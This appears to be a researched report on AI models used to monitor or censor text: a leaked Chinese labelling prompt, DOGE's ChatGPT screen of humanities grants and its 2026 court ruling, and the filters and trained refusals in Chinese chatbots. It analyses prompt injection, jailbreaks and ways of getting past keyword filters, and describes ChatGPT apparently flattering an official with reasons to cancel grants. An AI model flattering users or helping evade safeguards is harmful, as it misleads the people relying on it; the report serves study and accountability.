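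*Public opinion monitoring* means systematically tracking online discussion, usually so that a client can respond before a story grows. In China it is both a business and a state activity. The China Media Project traces the industry to 2007, when parents searching for their missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that had held more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in conditions close to slavery. The outrage spread online faster than officials could contain it. By 2008 state media, private companies and universities were setting up monitoring centres, which collected online material and warned clients about stories that might threaten them.

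Many clients were officials, but not all. *Southern Weekly* reported in 2013 that local governments made up 57 percent of clients. It also reported that the monitoring business of People's Daily Online, part of the Communist Party's newspaper, was about to pass 100 million yuan (around $16 million) in revenue. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes how GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state, was already selling a monitoring system to governments and businesses in 2009. GoLaxy's promotional material referred to the 2008 scandal over contaminated milk powder from the dairy company Sanlu, which would have given such a company its own reasons to watch public opinion.

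The mention of public opinion monitoring does not identify the client. The priorities are a better clue, since a dairy company would be unlikely to rank military news first. They suggest a government office, a government contractor, or a platform trying to meet its legal duties. Chinese platforms must pay to monitor what their users post, and some employ thousands of people to do it.

The dataset may also have been training material for a classifier, since the prompt gives the model the role of an annotator. Developers increasingly use machines for this kind of labelling. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, reported in early 2025 that machines did about 60 percent of data labelling. A company could pay for a large language model to label 133,000 articles once, train a small classifier on the results, and use it on millions of other articles at much lower cost.

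Monitoring is the best-supported of these readings because it is the purpose stated in the prompt, though the labels may also have served as training data. The model labels articles by subject, so it counts as a censor model only if those labels feed into decisions to remove articles or punish their writers. That is plausible in China, where "public-opinion management" includes removing unwanted content, but nobody has published a record of it in this case.

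The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the revelations, AIChief reports. The builder and the client remain unidentified.

### What a planted instruction could achieve

No attack on this system is publicly known, so its resistance to prompt injection has to be inferred from its design. It has the basic weakness, since an author could add a line that looks like part of the labelling instructions. The passages that the China Media Project quotes contain no warning about manipulated text. The prompt that Armstrong and Gorman wrote in 2022 did include such a warning, and readers still got past it.

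An author would not gain much by putting instructions to the model in an article. The model has no option to approve an article, so the instructions could at most change which category it chooses. If an article about a police detention went under sports, it would lose its priority, and an analyst might not read it that morning. The article would still have to get past the platform's filter, which may be a different model or a keyword list. The system also collected articles that were already online, so it does not seem to have controlled publication.

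An author would also have to know which label to ask for, since "sports" corresponds to a category in the list and "harmless" does not. An injected order might also make the model return a category that doesn't exist or an answer that is not valid JSON. The author has no way to know how the software that reads the answer would handle this. It might set the article aside for a person to inspect, which is bad for the author, or silently drop the entry, which would hide the article more thoroughly than a false label could.

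The model's JSON answer goes into the operator's records, where the article's author can't see it. The author therefore can't tell whether an injection worked, failed, or sat in an article that nobody collected. An automated search for a better injection needs that feedback. The leak partly makes up for this, because anyone with the prompt can now run it on DeepSeek or Ernie Bot, as the China Media Project did, and see which planted lines change the category. An injection that works there may fail against the operator's own model, and the operator may well have rewritten the prompt since March 2025.

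One false label matters even less for monitoring, because analysts look for stories that many people are discussing. If such a system had existed in 2007, one misfiled article about the brick kilns would have made no difference, because thousands of others were circulating. The planted line would survive when people reposted the article in full, but not when they retold the story in their own words.

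If the labels were training data, an injection would help its author even less, because one false label among 133,000 would barely affect the finished classifier. If many authors used exactly the same line and the labelling model obeyed it every time, the classifier might in principle learn to treat the line as a sign of sports news. That would take a lot of coordination among people who could not see whether it was working.

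A planted line also leaves evidence in the article. Suppose staff check two percent of the articles in low-priority categories, where an account of a police detention would probably stand out among the football results. They would have a 98 percent chance of missing a single misfiled article. But if 50 articles contained the same line, the chance that staff saw at least one would be about 64 percent, and they could then find the rest by searching for the line.

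The operator had stored the rules next to every article in an open database, so nobody needed an injection to obtain them. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reports that NetAskari also came across an unsecured dashboard for a Chinese police system that tracks foreigners, which had a tab for files on journalists. Such leaks can reveal far more than a model that returns one label, but outsiders cannot choose when they happen or which systems they expose. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* calls on democracies to require companies to disclose hidden moderation filters and to protect the researchers who test them, though neither measure would bind an operator in China.

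### The people who still read

How often a person sees a strange label depends on how many reviewers Chinese operators still employ. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, gives the fullest account of this. AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, the report found, but it works within what the industry calls human–machine collaboration. Software scans posts, flags possible violations and deletes some material within seconds, and people decide the cases that need political judgement.

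Ryan and colleagues examined a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, or more than 100 according to their key findings. Employers asked for "political acumen", a strong sense of what is sensitive in the news and the ability to spot topics that are becoming popular online. Some wanted reviewers who could read Uyghur or Tibetan. Most jobs required little more than a degree and basic computer skills. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), or roughly $2.40 to $4.80 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that rate, paying people to read everything on a large platform would be too expensive, but paying them to review difficult cases is affordable.

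Ryan and colleagues conclude that people remain necessary because the software handles satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive poorly. The job advertisements support this only indirectly. They show that companies were still hiring, but "political acumen" may be a stock phrase in them. They can't show what share of posts a person sees or how often the software is wrong. Ryan and colleagues also expect reliance on human reviewers to shrink as the technology improves.

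Baidu's commercial products show how models and human reviewers are supposed to divide the work, though the details come largely from Baidu itself. The company sells a platform in which models screen text, images and video, then block an item, restrict its spread or queue it according to the estimated probability that it breaks a rule. A second platform sends borderline items to human reviewers, logs every decision, has some decisions reviewed again, and uses the corrections to train the models. Both platforms run on Baidu's Ernie models, the family behind the chatbot that the China Media Project tried, but this still doesn't connect Baidu to the leaked prompt.

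In a system like this, a planted instruction that only partly works could be worse for the author than none. If it lowers the estimated probability of a violation from very high to moderate, the post goes to a person, who will see the instruction. The instruction would have to make the model rate the post as very likely harmless to avoid this, and the post might still come up in the second review. The screening models may also be classifiers that only output labels, which are unlikely to follow the instruction at all.

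Many of the advertisements also asked reviewers to report false positives, missed violations and new slang to the engineers. A reviewer who found a working injection could report it too, and the next version of the model might recognise it. Baidu also adds an author's repeated violations to a risk score that leads to heavier restrictions, and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, describes a similar system. An author who experiments from one account could lose it before finding an injection that works.

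Smaller platforms can hire human reviewers as well as rent software. Ryan and colleagues cite the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports work against internet censorship, for a count of more than 3,000 staffing companies that recruited or supplied censorship workers in 2025.

### Evidence from 2026

Documents from another Chinese company, Geedge Networks, suggest that the leaked prompt was not an isolated experiment. Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system that controls internet traffic in and out of China. Researchers at Vanderbilt University examined about 100,000 leaked Geedge documents and found that in early 2024 the company's staff were developing profiles of citizens from location, telephone and social media data. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* reports that the staff used AI models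 to classify people and to "detect harmful information", a phrase officials often use for political dissent.

The work appears to have stayed at the research stage. NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* says there is no evidence that Geedge has deployed the predictive tool, and that a shortage of advanced chips in 2024 forced the company to use older and less capable models. Such models may be easier to mislead with planted text. But someone writing a single post has very little control over what the model reads when a profile combines where people go with whom they call.

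Other recent findings concern chatbots more than the sorting of articles. HRIC (2026), the monthly digest of the group Human Rights in China, cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements, which lead providers to restrict or remove some content before publication. This affects what chatbots tell their users, which Chinese companies filter separately.

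The monitoring of posts has a clearer gap in minority languages. Ryan and colleagues report that the models behind Chinese censorship platforms handle the country's minority languages poorly, and that state-funded laboratories are developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor them. Lopez, in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China’s Ethnic Unity Law*, found signs that the gap persisted in late 2026, when the models he tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. A model that writes such text might still recognise it in a post. But if a censorship model can't read Kazakh, people writing in Kazakh don't need prompt injection to get past it.

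The law that Lopez examines, in force since the summer of 2026, also worsens the consequences of discovery. When a platform finds a post that undermines "ethnic unity", it must stop the post from spreading, keep the relevant records and report it to the authorities. If an injection failed, the records of the author's post would include the planted instruction.

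## The US grant review that asked ChatGPT about diversity

In March 2025, two US officials asked ChatGPT whether more than a thousand humanities grants had anything to do with diversity. The two men later had to explain their policy prompt under oath, whereas the builder of the leaked Chinese system is unknown.

They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to cut federal spending. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that pays for historical research, museums, archives and documentaries. In early April DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Organisations of scholars and writers sued. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who decided the case, reconstructs the review from emails, spreadsheets and testimony in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’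 Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### A keyword list and a one-line question

Executive orders had required agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology" as far as the law allowed. For each grant made since January 2021, NEH staff rated the connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12 the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, neither of whom had worked in government or on grants before. The leaders sent them the ratings the next day.

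Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for keywords, including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot", "solidarity", "citizenship" and "gay". His spreadsheet had categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and one of the "craziest" was for a book about prison movements and HIV/AIDS. The keywords matched subjects that Congress had told the agency to support, such as the culture of tribal communities.

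Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave it each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He asked for a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, published a list of exhibits that includes a longer version of the prompt, which also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

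That was the whole policy prompt. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, since a model can connect almost any project in history or literature with someone's culture or identity.

Fox put the answers into his spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale". But as in the vetting prompt of 2022, the verdict came before the explanation, so the explanation could not have affected it. Fox did not need an explanation from ChatGPT for the grants that the agency's staff had flagged, because according to ACLS he marked them all as involving DEI.

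### What ChatGPT flagged

The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace its old heating and cooling system. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, reports that the museum had promised better conditions for its collections and lower energy use. ChatGPT answered yes because better preservation served the goal of "providing greater access to diverse audiences", and added the hashtag "#DEI". The answer was about 155 characters long, which was longer than Fox had specified. The museum had already begun the work when DOGE cancelled the grant, but recovered about 70 percent of the money through a termination clause.

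ChatGPT considered 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment and flagged only two. One was for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, which wanted to adapt its buildings to climate change. These results suggest that ChatGPT's answers depended on small differences in how the descriptions presented very similar work.

The percentage of descriptions that ChatGPT flagged is easy to confuse with the percentage of grants that DOGE cancelled for any reason.

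| What was counted | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions given to ChatGPT | 1,162 (ACLS) or 1,163 (Rogelberg) | |
| Descriptions flagged as DEI | 1,057 (Rogelberg) | 91% of the descriptions |
| Grants on DOGE's lists "to cancel" | about 1,477 (McMahon) | 97% of grants cancelled or spared |
| Grants spared | about 40 (McMahon) or 42 (Rogelberg) | 3% of grants cancelled or spared |

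McMahon also uses the figure 1,057, but as the number of grants that the process identified as related to DEI and that DOGE terminated for that reason alone. If some of those grants were identified through the staff's ratings, ChatGPT's own rate was lower than 91 percent.

Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from these figures, because there was no definition of DEI to measure the verdicts against. But many of the explanations are hard to defend under any definition. ChatGPT flagged an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome because it would help people understand Roman history. It also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts, a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

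Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the finished lists without learning that ChatGPT had helped produce them. When lawyers later showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that several identified no DEI component. One concerned a project to digitise books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had flagged for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. However, the nine heating and cooling grants that passed suggest this isn't the full explanation. The wording of the question may explain most of the result, since a person told to answer yes if a humanities project related "at all" to diversity might have flagged many too.

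### The ruling of May 2026

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on May 7, 2026. She found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment because DOGE had withdrawn money from private scholars and institutions over the views it saw in their work. A new administration may set its own priorities for future grants, but she held that it could not take back existing ones to suppress ideas it disliked. She also found that the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes her finding that DOGE "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. She further held that DOGE could not lawfully have cancelled the agency's grants on any grounds, because Congress had given it no authority over them.

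The government argued that it had carried out the president's orders and reduced spending, and that a dispute about grants belonged in a court for contract claims. Its lawyers also suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, had done any classifying of grants by viewpoint. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this argument, saying that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations and blames the chatbot that wrote it.

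Neumann and colleagues want people to make the final decision because a model cannot be held accountable. In this case, a court held the operators accountable for the model's verdicts as if they had written them. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a verdict that an injection had changed, if officials adopted it without checking. But other federal courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision, and this one concerned a government body, whereas the First Amendment does not bind a private platform that removes posts.

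McMahon did not decide whether asking a chatbot is in itself an unlawfully careless way to decide, or "arbitrary and capricious" in legal terms, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. An agency with proper authority and a lawful criterion might therefore use a similar prompt and face a different legal test. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* wrongly reports that she found the process arbitrary and capricious.

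McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The order covers a class of affected grantees, according to *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a note by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. The government had to rescind its termination letters but did not have to pay the money immediately, as The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports. On the evening of the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

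### How the prompt became public

The grantees could not have learned about the prompt from the letters they received. DOGE sent a standard letter under McDonald's name, which said that the agency was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers went into spreadsheets that only officials saw, so an injection that made it recite its instructions would have shown them to Fox, who had written them, rather than to the grantees.

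The lawsuit eventually brought out the prompt instead. Under US law, a court that reviews an agency's decision is entitled to everything the decision-makers considered. The government first presented 27 documents as the complete record, but they contained no explanation of how the grants had been chosen and nothing about keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete, ordered the government to add to it, and allowed *discovery*, which lets each side obtain documents and testimony from the other.

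The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents. The evidence included Fox's spreadsheet, with the descriptions and ChatGPT's answers. Lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald on video in January 2026. The plaintiffs filed their motion with the exhibits in March, about a year after Fox used the prompt.

Discovery was much slower than extracting a prompt from a chatbot, and it required plaintiffs with a recognised injury and a judge willing to press the government. But it gave the plaintiffs the operator's own file, whereas an extracted prompt may be garbled or partly made up. They could also ask Fox why he had written the question and whether he had ever overruled an answer.

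The file was especially valuable because the prompt revealed so little about the rule. An author can work out what to avoid from a careful operator's policy prompt, but Fox left the meaning of DEI to ChatGPT, so learning what the rule meant in practice required studying the verdicts. Rerunning the prompt would be only a rough substitute, because OpenAI has since changed the models behind ChatGPT.

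Discovery also depends on what the operator has kept. Fox had saved the descriptions and answers in one place. If he had recorded only a "yes" or "no" from each answer, the plaintiffs might have had to rely on his memory. The dated records that Palla and colleagues recommend for finding moderation errors would also help people who challenge a verdict in court.

### Why an injection would not have saved a grant

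Fox's prompt had almost no technical protection against injection. He entered the question and the description together, apparently as a single user message. He didn't mark where the description began and ended or warn ChatGPT about manipulation. An attacker would only have needed to change the first word of ChatGPT's answer. Whether a planted instruction would have worked depends on the model, and nobody is known to have tried one on this prompt.

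The grantees, however, had no opportunity to try. They had applied before anyone knew of the screen, in some cases years before, and they could not revise the descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet in March 2025. An applicant would have had to foresee the screen and put the instruction in the original application. The expert reviewers, the agency's staff or the advisory council might then have rejected the application because it contained a strange sentence addressed to a machine. Some researchers and job applicants who expected a model to read their work have since planted such sentences in it.

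The instruction would also have had to reach the short description. Fox and Cavanaugh did not open the applications, so a sentence on the tenth page of a proposal could not have affected the verdict. The instruction would also have been lost if an official had summarised the project in new words. Some descriptions seem to preserve the applicants' language. One, for a book about American women in Paris, refers to a "long and tangled love affair" with the city, which sounds more like an author than an official. Another said a whaling museum's new pavilion would offer an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT repeated the word in its reason for flagging the grant. If the museum chose that word, its writing affected the verdict without giving the model any instruction. The museum had good reason to use it at the time, because the law requires the agency to give particular regard to underrepresented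 institutions and scholars.

Even a successful injection would probably have made no difference, because a "no" from ChatGPT did not protect a grant. By Rogelberg's figures, ChatGPT left 106 descriptions unflagged, but DOGE kept only 42 grants, so it must have cancelled at least 64 of the unflagged grants. An applicant with a "no" would have had at most a 40 percent chance of keeping the money. On April 1 McDonald asked Fox to spare every project whose "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald also wrote in the email that DOGE wanted to cancel grants to reduce the deficit, and ChatGPT's answers about diversity were irrelevant to that goal.

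Human decision-makers usually make prompt injection harder because they may notice what the model missed. Fox and Cavanaugh were an obstacle for a different reason. They accepted ChatGPT's answer when it supported a cancellation and were free to ignore it when it did not, so a grantee could have manipulated the answer and still lost the grant. The keyword list would also have matched "tribal" or "equality" in a description, regardless of any instructions that followed.

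### Book titles in Mason City, Iowa

The Iowa school district that Ethan Edwards looked into in 2023 gave ChatGPT even less to read, apparently only the titles of the library books it was judging. ChatGPT therefore had to rely on its training data, such as reviews, plot summaries and perhaps passages from the book. That may be enough for a correct answer about a famous novel, but the model may guess about an obscure one. An official who sees a confident "yes" cannot tell whether it was a guess.

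An instruction planted in a novel might have been in the training data, but as one line in the enormous quantity of text from which the model learned to predict words, it would be very unlikely to act as a command when somebody later typed in the title. The title was the only text by the author that the model received, so the instruction would have had to be in the title, and few publishers would accept that.

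Prompt injection can therefore work only if the prompt contains the author's own words, however weak the model's defences are. Most platforms that screen posts include those words, because the post is what they want the model to judge. In a review of grants, books or people, the operator may instead use a title, a database entry or a colleague's summary, and an outsider often cannot know which. McMahon's account of the NEH review shows that whether injection is possible can depend on one column of a spreadsheet.

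A summary protects the censor model only if the summariser is not itself open to prompt injection. An official who condenses a proposal will normally leave out a sentence addressed to a machine. But if another language model writes the summary, an injection in the proposal could make the summary misleadingly innocent. Web search can also expose the censor model to the author's words, because a chatbot that looks up a novel before answering may add the author's website to its prompt, along with any instruction on the page.

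Leaving the author's words out of the prompt also reduces accuracy. Mason City would have had a better basis for its decisions if it had pasted in whole chapters, but every author on the list could then have included instructions to the model in their text.

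## The filters around Chinese chatbots

A user of a Chinese chatbot can send it any text, see the result at once and try again, whereas the scholars who lost their grants had no chance to address ChatGPT. An instruction that defeats censorship should therefore be easier to find than in the grant case. However, the companies that run Chinese chatbots restrict them in two ways, and an instruction can directly influence only one of them.

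The companies train the language model to refuse certain political questions or to answer them with the official position. They also run separate filters, which can block a question before the model answers, end the response after a web search, or remove an answer while the model is still writing it. In any of these cases, the user may get a short apology and not know what produced it.

### What the rules require

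China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes Article 4, which requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids, among other things, content that incites separatism or harms "the nation's image". A company whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. By the regulator's count, 238 services did so in 2024.

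The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to draft it. It calls for each company to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks to "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. To check what users type, companies must use "keywords, classification models, and other means". The standard defines a classification model as one that outputs categories, so these models are label-only classifiers.

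The standard also requires a company to test its language model with at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones. The permitted questions cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refused to discuss politics at all would fail. In another test, at least 90 percent of the model's raw output must be free of the listed risks, so a company can't pass by adding a filter.

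A model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. On a service with millions of users, that error rate would result in many forbidden answers, so the company has good reason to add a filter.

The test questions don't have to include any attacks. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise points out that the tests are simple questions and answers that don't try to trick the model. Under the final standard, companies should monitor input for injection attacks, but an assessor only checks that they have a plan and keep logs. The standard is a recommendation, not a law. In practice, according to Bit Wise, the authorities run their own tests before approving a service, and the technology company NetEase advises developers to aim for a refusal rate of 97 percent.

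### Locating the filters

The most detailed study of the filters is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba). With three experts on Chinese information controls, they prepared 80 sensitive questions and put each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, a program typed each version into every service five times, in a new chat each time and with web search available, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service.

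A chatbot's website sends an answer to the user's browser in small pieces. The researchers decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the server and compared it with what the page displayed. If an error arrived before any search or answer, a filter had stopped the question. If search results arrived but no answer followed, the block came after the search. If part of an answer arrived and then disappeared from the page, a filter had stopped the answer.

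Some services made the filtering stage easy to identify. Qwen's error messages, for example, named it as "input" or "output". Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error, so the researchers relied on indirect signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a new subject, and the results for those two are somewhat less certain.

| Service | Questions it blocked at least once (of 240) | Blocks on the question | Blocks during or after the search | Blocks on the answer |
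| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 1 | 107 | 396 |
| Kimi | 117 | 60 | 121 | 203 |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 80 | 7 | 143 |
| Qwen | 62 | 165 | 0 | 58 |
| Doubao | 14 | 55 | 0 | 7 |

The last three columns count attempts, and several of these numbers were calculated from the totals and percentages in the paper. In one place the paper gives 143 as DeepSeek's blocks on questions, but its percentages show that these were blocks on answers. The services blocked about 1,400 of 6,000 attempts, or 23 percent. They differed widely even though the companies are under the same law. For example, Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao.

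If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked that question in all five runs. All four blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, in both simplified and traditional Chinese, and another about the meaning of "May 35th", a way of writing June 4 that avoids the date of the massacre. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two English questions about disputed territory that it usually answered in full in Chinese. This looks more like a mismatch between two word lists than a policy.

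Answers were blocked much less consistently. Of 349 questions that led to a blocked answer, only 29 did so in all five runs. The chatbot writes a new answer each time, so even a consistent filter may find a forbidden name in one answer and not in the next. Blocking was most reliable for questions that almost force the model to mention a particular name or topic. When Ablove and colleagues asked DeepSeek who leads China, the filter removed the answer in at least four of five runs in every language, because a correct answer names Xi Jinping.

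Results also varied with web search. DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer 22 percent of the time after searching and 88 percent when it skipped the search. Search results may have brought sensitive material into its answers. But the service controlled when it searched, and it may have searched more often for questions that were harder to answer safely. Baidu-Chat showed the opposite pattern, with 65 percent of answers unblocked after a completed search and 2 percent after an abandoned one.

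The researchers worked mainly from the United States. They found the same kinds of blocking in shorter tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but the study includes no tests from mainland China.

### Answers that arrived and then disappeared

The answer filters acted on text that was already being sent, so they often blocked it too late to keep it from the user's computer. In DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that had arrived before a block was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Kimi's filter cut answers off earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the entire answer even when it displayed only a word or two.

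In an example from the researchers' conference slides, someone asks Qwen about mass surveillance in China. The browser receives links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*, then several sentences about the government's monitoring network, its effect on daily life and the cameras in Chinese cities. One of the sentences is about the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. Then an error message arrives, and the page replaces the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per question and DeepSeek sent 18. The links stayed on the user's computer even if no answer followed. The Great Firewall blocks seven of the 33 websites that appeared most often in the results, so the chatbots were retrieving pages that a reader in mainland China couldn't open.

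Most users would see none of this except a few sentences that appear briefly and then vanish. Reading the rest requires tools for inspecting web traffic. The companies can stop the leak by holding back each answer until the filter has checked it, though this would slow the chatbot. Ablove and colleagues warn that the leaks may not last.

The leaks also show that an injection could have added little in these cases. In about 800 attempts, the model had already begun to answer when a filter intervened, so there was no refusal to overcome.

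### What an override can reach

Ablove and colleagues conclude that the services still rely on older blocking methods like those Chinese companies developed for chat apps and search engines. Their best evidence is that every question stopped at the first stage contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own. They eventually got every blocked question past the filters by making enough small changes to its wording or spelling. A capable language model would probably have recognised a slightly misspelled name, so their success suggests that no such model was checking the text.

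The researchers could only observe the filters from outside. A small classifier that only outputs a label might react to the same phrases as consistently as a word list, and some services may use both. The difference hardly matters for prompt injection, because neither kind of filter follows instructions.

Suppose a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and adds an instruction override. The filter matches the place and the year and blocks the message before the model can answer, so the override has no effect. If the user asks instead about surveillance, which Qwen's filter let through in the example above, the override might get a model trained to refuse to answer. But the next filter still checks the answer against its list of forbidden words. A successful override can even make a block more likely, since a frank answer contains more of those words than an evasive one.

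The same applies to an instruction that somebody plants in a web page for the chatbot to find. It might change what the chatbot writes, but the filter would treat the result like any other answer.

A user can get an answer past the filter by telling the chatbot to avoid certain words. The filter misses the answer because the words have changed, as it would if a person had disguised them by hand.

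### Refusals trained into the model

The filters accounted for far more of the censorship in the 2025 tests than trained refusals did. Ablove and colleagues counted only 57 stock refusals that appeared to come from the models themselves, 36 of them from DeepSeek. No question produced such a refusal in all five runs. This comparison slightly understates the effect of training, because the filters kept some of the most sensitive questions from reaching the models, and a model can also censor without refusing. When the researchers asked Qwen in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, one answer described a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned the official announcement and reports of an affair.

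Pan and Xu measured refusals on a larger scale. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models through developer interfaces, generally 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or general caution can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which had the lowest rate of the Chinese models, was the only one of them released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the law causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove it. Companies can also filter what passes through these interfaces, so the refusals may not be due to training alone.

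DeepSeek's R1 allows a cleaner test because anyone can download and run it without the company's website and filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models didn't treat as harmful. Most came from Reddit and Twitter. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it skipped the reasoning. It gave a stock positive statement about China in 97.3 percent of cases and refused outright in the rest. One of its refusals has the same wording as the stock refusal that Ablove and colleagues recorded on DeepSeek's website, which supports their view that the website's refusal came from the model and not from a filter.

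The researchers selected these prompts because R1 had censored them, so the prompts can't show how often R1 censors in general. To measure that rate, the researchers generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation that ended in famine.

R1's censorship was weaker in some languages. When Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The censorship was also easy to undo. A jailbreak that exploited the missing reasoning got R1 to answer 97.86 percent of the prompts in full.

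DeepSeek's models differ greatly in how much they censor. V3, the model behind the website in the study of filters, censored 13 percent of the prompts that R1 censored. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, a process called distillation, censored 0.3 percent or less.

Training a model to censor takes little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell, but it also began to censor Chinese topics that the added examples had not covered. A company that trains a model to refuse one topic therefore can't be sure which others it will refuse, whereas an entry in a keyword list affects only text that contains the keyword.

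### An attack that often backfired

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tested what they call prompt injection on politically sensitive prompts. The attack puts the user's request inside an imaginary scenario where an emotional reason to comply conflicts with the model's safety rules. Everything is in the user's own message, so this is a jailbreak rather than prompt injection, and the results are about trained refusals, not censor models.

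The researchers used 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in five countries, and half from a collection of questions sensitive in China, which the researchers had adapted to other countries. GPT-4o sorted the responses into refusals, partial refusals, full answers and failures (irrelevant or nonsensical text). The refusal rate excludes failures, but the share of full answers is a percentage of all responses.

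| Model | Refusals before the attack | Refusals after | Full answers before | Full answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 29.7% | 34.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 21.8% | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 25.8% | 27.4% | 51.9% | 47.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 29.7% | 59.1% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 5.2% |
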